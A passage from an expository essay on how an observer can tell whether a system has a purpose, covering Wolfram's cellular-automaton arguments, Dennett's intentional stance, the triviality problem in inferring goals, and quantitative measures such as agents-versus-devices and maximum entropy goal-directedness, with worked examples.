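He called his own arguments very weak, and thought they might fail for beings who had advanced far beyond concerns such as survival. If his arguments are right, we could talk to aliens more easily once we had found them, but this wouldn't help us find them by looking for arithmetic, because processes that a blind search finds so quickly can also arise without anyone intending them. People often propose the sequence of prime numbers as a universal sign of intelligence, but Wolfram rejects it for this reason, as a vast range of systems can generate primes.

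### Complexity and minimality

Wolfram argues that complexity is no better a sign of purpose than any particular pattern, and his main evidence comes from cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines its next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Under Wolfram's rule 254, a cell becomes black if any of the three cells was black. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite of that colour otherwise.

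Starting from a single black cell, both patterns grow by one cell on each side at every step:

| Step | Rule 254 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ■ | ■ |
| 1 | ■■■ | ■■■ |
| 2 | ■■■■■ | ■■□□■ |
| 3 | ■■■■■■■ | ■■□■■■■ |
| 4 | ■■■■■■■■■ | ■■□□■□□□■ |

Rule 254 produces a solid triangle, while the inside of rule 30's triangle becomes so irregular that it looks random. The two rules are about equally short, so the complexity of rule 30's pattern isn't evidence that anyone planned it.

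Wolfram thinks that someone who wanted a steadily expanding pattern would more plausibly have set up rule 254 than rule 30, because rule 30 also does a lot that is irrelevant to that purpose. He suggests that perhaps we could recognise a system made for a purpose by whether it is the minimal one that achieves it.

Ordinary engineering seldom produces minimal systems, but Wolfram expects more advanced technology to come closer. He illustrates this with automata that double the width of a black pattern. One that works step by step, as a traditional engineer might design it, needs six colours. Another works on many cells at once and needs only four. Wolfram could not think of anything simpler, so he in effect searched all 7,625,597,484,987 three-colour rules of the same general kind and found 4,277 that work.

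The fastest three-colour rule is also slightly faster than the four-colour rule. For an input n cells wide, Wolfram gives the number of steps as 2n² + n for the six-colour rule, 3n for the four-colour rule and 3n − 1 for the fastest three-colour rule. An input of 10 cells therefore takes 210, 30 and 29 steps.

The three-colour rules are the best candidates for advanced technology, but they do not look like technology. Wolfram says that many behave in more complex ways than familiar artefacts, and that some look more like natural systems. Someone who came across one would probably not guess that its purpose was to double its input. They might also wrongly conclude that a rule always doubles its input, because Wolfram found one that does so correctly for every input until it first fails at width 24.

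Wolfram himself raises several objections to the test. Finding the minimal rule can be arbitrarily difficult because many systems are computationally irreducible, his term for systems whose behaviour can only be found by running them. An observer may therefore be unable to check whether a rule is minimal. Even a minimal rule would not prove that anyone had intended the result, because, as Wolfram admits, a search like his own is straightforward enough that it might occur in nature without purpose or intelligence.

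The test also requires the observer to see the mechanism. A radio astronomer receives only a signal, which many rules could have produced. Wolfram considers whether a signal alone could be evidence of purpose if it were easy to describe as the solution to a problem but hard to explain by a mechanism. He concludes that no such signal exists, because a simple mechanical search will find the solution to any problem whose solutions can be checked. The search might take an enormous amount of computation, but natural systems often do more computation than systems people build for a purpose.

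Another difficulty is that the observer has to choose a candidate purpose before asking whether the system is minimal for it. Rule 30 does a lot that is irrelevant to steady expansion, but people use its disorder to generate sequences that appear random. Wolfram accepts that what looks like a meaningful purpose depends on the observer's framework. Producing the digits of pi would seem sensible to someone trained in traditional mathematics but pointless to anybody else. A system can also be minimal in different ways, such as using the fewest colours or taking the fewest steps. An observer free to choose both the purpose and the measure could find a purpose for many rules.

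Even a perfect version of the test would show only that somebody made a system for a purpose. An archaeologist could use it to learn about the people who made an object, but it could not show that a bacterium or a colony has purposes of its own.

### Whether the weather has a mind

Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. He supports this general hypothesis with many examples of simple programs. In the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he applies it to a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on another planet. The craft sends a probe, the patterns change slightly, and it sends another. An alien craft exchanging radio signals with the Earth would do much the same. Wolfram holds that the computations on the two planets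 are equally sophisticated.

Stephen Wolfram concludes that we should count the weather as an "alien intelligence", though there is no obvious way to ascribe purposes or intentions to what it computes. In *A New Kind of Science*, he similarly says that the difficulty in finding extraterrestrial intelligence is finding a system whose details are similar enough to ours for us to recognise it, rather than a shortage of sophisticated computation.

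But sophisticated computation is neither enough for goal-directed behaviour nor necessary for it, so the principle does not show that the weather has purposes we have failed to recognise. The same laptop can run a chess program or a program that shuffles numbers, and the shuffling may be just as hard to predict as the chess. Only the chess program changes its moves when its opponent does something unexpected, so that it can still win. A thermostat does almost no computation, yet it corrects for a draught. If a hurricane is slightly goal-directed, as McShea and Babcock believe, that is because it steadies itself after a disturbance, not because its winds are hard to calculate.

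Minsky argued that if people can't say how the intelligence of a storm or a stone resembles ours, it makes no sense to use the same word. He also argued that coral animals do not solve problems when they build reefs larger than the pyramids, because evolution did the work extremely slowly and the animals cannot learn to build anything new. This is reasonable about intelligence but settles less about purpose, since a creature that cannot learn may still pursue food. The weather might have aims that no human could interpret, but its computing power gives no reason to believe that it does.

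### Traces of purpose in the details

The minimality test starts from a suspected purpose. In *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), Wolfram proposed a way an observer might recognise purpose without first suspecting a particular one. He argues that adapting to an overall purpose leaves a trace in a system's detailed workings, and that this trace is much the same for any simple purpose. He calls the process "bulk orchestration", and his main example is how living things direct even individual large molecules.

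His evidence comes from automata with four colours, which have about 10³⁸ possible rules. In one experiment, the target was a row with equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps, starting from a single cell. He began with a rule that does nothing, changed it at random one small piece at a time, and kept each change that did not take the result further from the target. One run took about 4,000 changes to reach the target exactly. He tried many other targets, including patterns that grow at a given rate and patterns that repeat or die out after 50 steps.

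The successful rules tended to produce patterns in a style that Wolfram calls "mechanoidal". These patterns had repeated motifs and fairly independent parts, like small pieces of machinery, with limited patches of irregular behaviour between them. To measure how regular the patterns were, he compressed them with an ordinary file-compression program, which shortens regular patterns more than irregular ones. Rules chosen at random mostly gave patterns that were either very simple or very irregular, and the evolved patterns tended to fall in between. As a rule evolved, its pattern usually became more irregular at first and then more regular as it approached the target.

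If this holds generally, an observer who found mechanoidal behaviour in an unfamiliar organism could infer that something had shaped it for an end, without knowing what the end was. However, Wolfram mostly started with a purpose and looked for signs of it, whereas an observer would have to infer a purpose from the signs. Similar behaviour also appears in systems that were not shaped for an end. Wolfram links mechanoidal behaviour to a class of automata that includes rule 110, whose moving structures he had earlier compared to engineering and purposeful human activity. He found most such rules while exploring the simplest possible programs, and had not selected them to do anything.

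The trace is also evidence of selection, but this leaves open whether the selected system itself pursues an end. In these experiments, Wolfram chose the target, and an automaton with three neat blocks of colour does nothing to restore them if someone changes a cell. In a separate experiment on getting equal amounts of each colour, he wanted rules that could withstand such changes, so he had to disturb the automata during their evolution and select for resistance.

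Selection does not always leave an obvious trace either. Wolfram found that an easy target leaves a lot of irregular behaviour in place. Most of the rules he evolved to die out after exactly 50 steps worked for no obvious reason, and an observer looking for small mechanisms would probably have overlooked them.

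## The intentional stance and why any system can be described as having a goal

An observer who cannot find the mechanism behind a system's behaviour can still ask whether it helps to treat the system as if it wanted something. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett made this the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. His account relies on an interpreter, as does the cyberneticists' phrase "may be interpreted", but he also held that the interpreter could be right or wrong.

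### Three ways to predict what something will do

Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, you work out what a thing consists of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting that a pot left on the heat will burn. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, this prediction may fail, and you have to go back to the physical stance.

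Taking the intentional stance toward a system means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. The strategy also works on mammals, fish and even clams, which stay shut as long as they "believe" there is danger. To explain how to protect a water pump from lightning, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to the ground but is sometimes fooled into taking the second-best one.

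Dennett claims that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. On his view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. He therefore does not try to separate things that really have beliefs and desires from things that people merely find it useful to treat that way.

### The lectern and the thermostat

The intentional stance seems to apply to far too much. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose a belief and a desire to fit, so the stance gives us no new predictions.

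Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, but only as the most minimal case he can think of. We might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but it has no concept of heat. The same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it a way to see people shivering, let it buy its own fuel, and taught it enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, each addition would make it suit fewer other jobs and leave an observer less freedom in deciding what its beliefs are about. Dennett thinks there is no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real beliefs suddenly begin.

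An engineer who fully understands a thermostat can predict its behaviour without the intentional stance, just as everyone can with the lectern. The thermostat would then seem to count as having desires for most people but not for the engineer. Dennett finds it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

### The Martians and the real pattern

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this difficulty with a story about Martians who find human beings as simple as thermostats. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything.

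Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But if they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way, they have missed a real pattern.

He also imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Someone is coming home with the boss within the hour, and she asks them to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate details such as the car slowing down at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to it.

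The Martians could presumably also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently. They could therefore find the pattern, but they have no reason to look for it. Dennett's argument requires only the weaker claim that the pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account, in which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with some stray dots, the sender can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. As the number of stray dots grows, the list of exceptions eventually cancels the saving.

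Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and is otherwise off. People have shown how to build a computer out of these cells, and it could run a chess program. An observer could predict the program's next move perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps. If they recognised it as a chess player, they could instead work out its most likely move in their head, with some risk of error.

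A short description of a system's behaviour shows that the behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern is one of beliefs and desires. A lectern's behaviour is very easy to describe briefly, yet Dennett's test excludes the lectern because "it wants to stay put" is no improvement on "it stays put". The test therefore requires comparing the intentional description with others, not just finding a goal that fits.

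### The triviality problem

An observer can always find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. Suppose a small machine turns left every time it comes to a fork in a tunnel. Its policy, the complete rule for what it does in each situation, is to turn left. The observer tries to explain this with a utility function, R, that scores turning left as 1 and turning right as 0. A perfect maximiser of R always takes the higher score, so it turns left.

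Reversing the sign gives left a score of −1 and leaves right at 0. A perfect minimiser of this function, −R, also turns left, because left has the lower score. If both directions score 0, turning left is as good as turning right. A machine that turned left whatever the scores would behave the same way.

| Score for left | Score for right | How the machine chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
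| 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Turns left |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Turns left |
| 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the scores | Turns left |

In the first case the machine's goal is to go left, and it succeeds. In the second its goal is to go right, and it fails every time. In the third it has no goal. Ng and Russell had noticed by 2000 that a score of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recount in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

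Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that all three constructions work for every policy. In the first, the observer scores whatever the system does in each situation as 1 and everything else as 0. A planner is their term for a way of choosing, which they treat as a function p that turns a utility function R into a policy π. A planner p and a goal R fit a system with policy π if p(R) = π. For any R and any π there is a planner that fits, since a planner can ignore R and produce π.

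Every policy serves some goal perfectly, and it also fits any other goal if the observer can choose how well or badly the system pursues it. This is the triviality problem. It means that finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system has a purpose, let alone that particular purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the system's whole policy, so watching for longer does not help. Someone who knew that the system chose perfectly could learn more about its goal by watching it in many environments. But an observer of an unfamiliar system does not know how well it chooses.

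### Why simplicity does not solve it

If a machine goes left, it seems perverse to explain this by saying that its goal is to go right and it always gets it wrong. We might expect Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, to rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a planner and goal are by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

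If a planner and a goal fit a policy, running the planner on the goal produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Changing the sign of both the planner and the goal also takes very little code, so a sensible account of what a person wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.

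What counts as "very little" depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which steps such as changing a sign are short to write, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also argue, but do not prove, that any account of a person that other people would accept is more complicated than the trivial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of every such bias. If they are right, Occam's razor would count against the true account.

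The result also limits how far compression can support Dennett's view. "It is trying to win" is far shorter than a list of a chess program's moves, but we can put that whole description into the planner and leave the goal empty. A defender of Dennett could reply that the goal is still there, because the planner now contains a search for checkmate. That seems right, but the reply depends on how the planner works, and not only on which pairs of planner and goal fit the behaviour.

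People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot have come from observation alone. They may be reliable when people interpret their neighbours, but an observer has much less reason to trust them when interpreting an unfamiliar organism.

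### Adding beliefs

An observer who can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goals has even more freedom. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start with a policy, which specifies what a system would do, or how likely it would be to take each action, after any series of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and sends it sensations. At each step, this environment may also produce a success signal, which the system cannot detect.

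The description fits if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, and the success signal represents what it wants. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one. For a salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream, the observer could imagine that the stream still flows.

McGregor and colleagues' first result is that every system, including a thermostat, a storm or a tossed coin, fits at least one such description. The observer need only imagine an environment, called "doom", in which success is impossible. Every policy then has zero chance of success, so none does better than the system's own.

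Doom fits everything equally well, so it seems reasonable to ask for a description that fits only the system in question. McGregor and colleagues' companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that such a description exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same inputs.

Suppose the machine in the tunnel has a 3/4 chance of success at each step until it turns right, after which it can never succeed. If it always turns left, its chance of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero, so the machine is certain to succeed eventually. A machine that tosses a coin at the first fork and always turns left afterwards has a 1/4 chance of no success at the first step and a 1/2 chance of turning right, so it has a 1/8 chance of never succeeding. Any other departure from always turning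 left also lowers the chance of success.

A random policy cannot be the only best one, because its chance of success is an average of the chances of the options it picks between. If turning left succeeds with probability a and turning right with probability b, choosing by a fair coin flip succeeds with probability (a + b)/2, which is never more than the larger of a and b.

Such contrived descriptions remain valid as a system gains experience. If a policy is the best for an imagined environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is the best for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, except that the observer must also assume that the system has not yet succeeded.

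McGregor and colleagues explain this assumption with an example. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at once and entering environment X, and otherwise fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell X from Y. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. The system should choose B, even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded.

The results change if the rival policies are limited, for example by a lack of memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember passing the first. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns off stays on the motorway. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. The best policy for a driver with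 no memory is therefore a random one.

These theorems rule out any test based only on whether some goal and beliefs fit a system's behaviour. They do not refute Dennett, who excluded the lectern because taking the intentional stance towards it gained us nothing. McGregor and colleagues say their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which descriptions are better, or for which systems the stance is more productive. They suspect the answer may lie in limits like the driver's. Other researchers have tried to measure the gain from the stance numerically.

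Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an interpretation to fit a machine's internal states as well as its outward behaviour. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything relevant.) The observer assigns a belief to each internal state. When the machine receives an input, its next state must correspond to the belief given by Bayes' rule, and its output must be the best action given that belief and some goal. The machine's workings therefore limit what an observer can ascribe to it. But McGregor and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind, which dealt only with beliefs, set fairly weak conditions and allowed more than one interpretation of the same system.

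### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue more generally that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make first. They take four conditions for agency, mostly from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

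- **A boundary.** The system must be separate from its surroundings. But when a person uses a stick, an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, an observer could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world.
- **A source of action.** The system must produce its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. But whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the observer puts into it.
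- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
- **Adaptivity.** The system must adjust what it does to what it senses. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

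The argument is stronger for some of the four than for others. Choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about, so different answers about a person and about a person with a stick do not conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their case does not rest on the boundary alone. The disagreement about adaptivity disappears once people say which kind of change they mean.

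The condition about goals is harder to dismiss, because it rests on the triviality problem. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, but they show only that the observer has to choose one. Some principles may be better than others. For example, a principle that allowed us to say a rock has the goal of convincing people that it is a rock would be useless for predicting what rocks do. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles are defensible, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power, as in Dennett's approach, could be one.

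### Whether a relative purpose is a real one

Something can be relative to a frame and still be real. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving quickly relative to the track, and both are facts. Physicists can calculate one speed from the other, but nobody has a similar rule for converting the purposes found in one frame into those found in another. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically.

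Dennett answers that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett observes that although people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has done so by betting on them.

Dennett accepts that more than one pattern may be real. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do, but sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each treats their own mistakes as noise, and over the years both would make money by betting on her behaviour. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. He goes further than Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different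 numbers for the same temperature and so never conflict.

If Dennett is right, an observer might establish that a system has a purpose even if there is no single correct answer about what that purpose is. Further investigation would not settle the question, because there would be nothing more to find.

A realist such as Jerry Fodor rejects this. He holds what Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism", the view that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in someone's behaviour comes from matching structures in the brain. If so, Brown and Jones could not both be right where they disagree, and examining Ella's brain closely enough would show who was wrong. A realist could also distinguish some of the explanations of the tunnel machine, because a machine that compares two scores has different parts from one that simply turns left.

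But looking inside the machine does not easily separate the first two rows of the table. Suppose the machine compares two voltages and turns towards the higher one. The same circuit takes the better direction if we call the voltage a measure of how good a direction is, and the worse direction if we call it a measure of how bad a direction is. A realist therefore has to explain what makes the voltage stand for one and not the other.

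Dennett claims that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, not that it is false. Behaviour can be orderly without a matching set of instructions inside the system, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If a visitor from another planet planned, bargained and kept appointments, but had nothing inside that matched its apparent desires, Fodor's realist would have to say that it wanted nothing, while Dennett would say that it had whichever desires best predicted its behaviour.

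## Measuring whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanism

One reply to the triviality problem is that an observer should ascribe a goal to a system only if the goal predicts the system's behaviour well enough to justify assuming it. By this test, an observer can say that a chess program wants to win, but not that a lectern wants to stay put.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system as a device by how it responds to each input, or as an agent by what it is trying to achieve. They accept that an observer can describe any physical system either way, and calculate which description is more probable given the system's behaviour.

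Three of Dennett's examples illustrate how explanations by goal and by mechanism compare. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. For a thermostat, the two explanations are about equally simple, since "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near 20°C". The Go program AlphaGo contained a network that could play well without looking ahead. Describing that network as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win.

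### Agents and devices

The calculation starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents. The observer gives each list a prior probability of 1/2 and divides it among the members. Each hypothesis assigns some probability to the actions that the system actually took, which is its likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods over each list, weighted by the priors, gives one figure for devices, M_d, and one for agents, M_g. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

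M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose that a small animal comes to a fork ten times, with food on the left five times and on the right five times. It goes to the food nine times, and its one mistake is a left turn. An observer considers three devices and two agents, where "usually" means 90 per cent of the time:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Device that usually turns left | 1/6 | 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00005 |
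| Device that usually turns right | 1/6 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0000007 |
| Device that turns at random | 1/6 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| Agent that usually seeks food | 1/4 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387 |
| Agent that usually avoids food | 1/4 | 0.9 × 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.0000000009 |

The devices average about 0.00034 and the agents about 0.0194, so the probability that the animal is an agent is about 98 per cent. If it had turned left all ten times, that probability would have been about 1 in 20,000.

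The observer might then remember a fourth device, which usually turns towards the smell of food and predicts the ten turns exactly as well as the food-seeking agent does. If each of the four devices has a prior probability of 1/8, the probability that the animal is an agent falls from 98 to 66 per cent, although the animal has done nothing new.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device followed a fixed rule that chose the next move from the previous move and the kind of square in front, and there were about 10¹⁴ possible rules. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and sometimes made mistakes.

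When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device description explained its movement better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent were about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was so hard to reach that reaching it outweighed the inefficient route.

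In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon but changed course for the green one before arriving. When agents had to keep a single goal throughout, devices predicted these moves about a trillion times better. Once agents could occasionally change goals, they predicted the moves better than devices did, by an even larger factor. The second comparison is fairer because people do change their minds, but an observer of an unfamiliar organism might not think to allow for this.

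The method also compares only the two lists, so it can favour one even when both explain the behaviour poorly. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. But a hypothesis that gave each direction a 1/4 chance would have predicted the moves about 20 times better than the devices did.

McGregor and colleagues think their theorems challenge this approach. Every deterministic system is uniquely the best at pursuing some contrived goal, so there is no special kind of behaviour by which to recognise agents. In the grid, however, the triangle could not count as an agent whose goal was to run in circles, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons. The list keeps the test from being trivial, so the result depends on how well the list was chosen.

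### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random guessing does, rather than choosing between a goal-based and a mechanistic description.

A goal makes no prediction until we know how good the system is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of success the system could have. For each level, they find the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that would achieve that much. This adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal itself. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the real one. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

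MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | x) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the most random policies for U, D is one of the system's decisions, x is what the system observes before making that decision, and n_D is the number of options for D. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Take a mouse that smells which of two paths leads to cheese and chooses the correct one 90 per cent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. For this choice, the most random policies all go towards the cheese with probability

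e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how strongly the goal affects the choice. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. The best prediction of this mouse makes the probability 0.9, so β is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Using logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂(1/2) ≈ −0.14 − 0.33 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that chooses the right path 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, they calculate a score of 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that is always right scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two paths, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options.

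We can read the score as the amount of evidence for a goal. Ten choices at 0.53 bits each give 5.3 bits, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of a mouse that seeks cheese over one that chooses at random. The table above gives the same ratio between the agent that seeks food and the device that turns at random.

A mouse that took the *wrong* path 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.53 bits, with β negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is just as unlikely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the result could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. Either way, a high score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's choices, but the sign is needed to tell whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

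### Searching for an unknown goal

If the observer does not know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of candidate utility functions and take the highest score. This is easy for the mouse, because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any number other than zero, leaves the score unchanged. An observer who suspects only that cheese matters has just three candidates to consider: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

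In larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function and is adjusted step by step to improve the prediction. This search can stop at a fairly good utility function when a better one exists, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

If goals can refer to the system's own actions and the class of goals is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which brings back the triviality problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals only over outcomes, such as getting the cheese. This is reasonable for a mouse but would be a mistake for a dancer, whose goal may simply be to make certain movements.

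They tested the search in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the goal was in the top right corner, a cliff ran along the top row, and wind sometimes blew the system upwards. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and each time measured a policy that was optimal for the true goal. The scores are in natural units:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
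|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score from the search stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy's path better than the true goal did. In the first row, the search probably missed the true goal, which would have scored higher than the one it found.

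The search therefore found a goal in every case, but the wrong one in the larger regions. The policy was optimal for four squares, but an observer who trusted the best score would have concluded that its goal included only the nearest ones.

Means and ends are also hard to separate. Suppose that the mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only by changing where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for its final position must then be at least as high as the score for the cheese. An observer can therefore detect a goal without waiting to see what the system is ultimately after. But a high score for reaching a place does not show that being there is an end rather than a means.

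### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on awkward cases, first by removing the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so they argue that the definition cannot distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one pursuing cheese, and that it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything the agent cannot influence.

The definition gives the opposite result. If nothing the mouse does affects its chance of getting cheese, the most random policy is to choose completely at random, so predicting from the goal is no better than guessing and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that 0 is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence that the mouse has that goal.

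The case is more troubling if the mouse is hungry and searches every corner. It wants cheese, as the salmon wants to reach its dried-up stream, but it still scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the score measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not mean the goal is absent.

Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move. The stone has only one option, so its highest possible score is log 1, which is 0. They accept that the definition may already deal with this case.

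They then replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. Both directions have the same utility, u, so for any value of β the probability of going left is

e^(βu) / (e^(βu) + e^(βu)) = 1/2.

Even a mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of reaching the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the answer depends on how the observer sets up the problem. They are right that an observer who gave a higher utility to falling in from the left would get a different score, but it would measure a different goal.

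Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If cheese is the only food that ever appears in the grid, the goals of getting cheese and getting food both score 0.53 bits, so the definition cannot distinguish them. This makes the mouse's purpose hard to identify, but it does not weaken the evidence that the mouse has one.

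The final example has two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and respond to the other. If one mouse sees the other moving away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. The definition uses causal diagrams with a single agent and no loops, so it does not cover two mice that each adjust to the other's strategy. Methods from game theory can handle some such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

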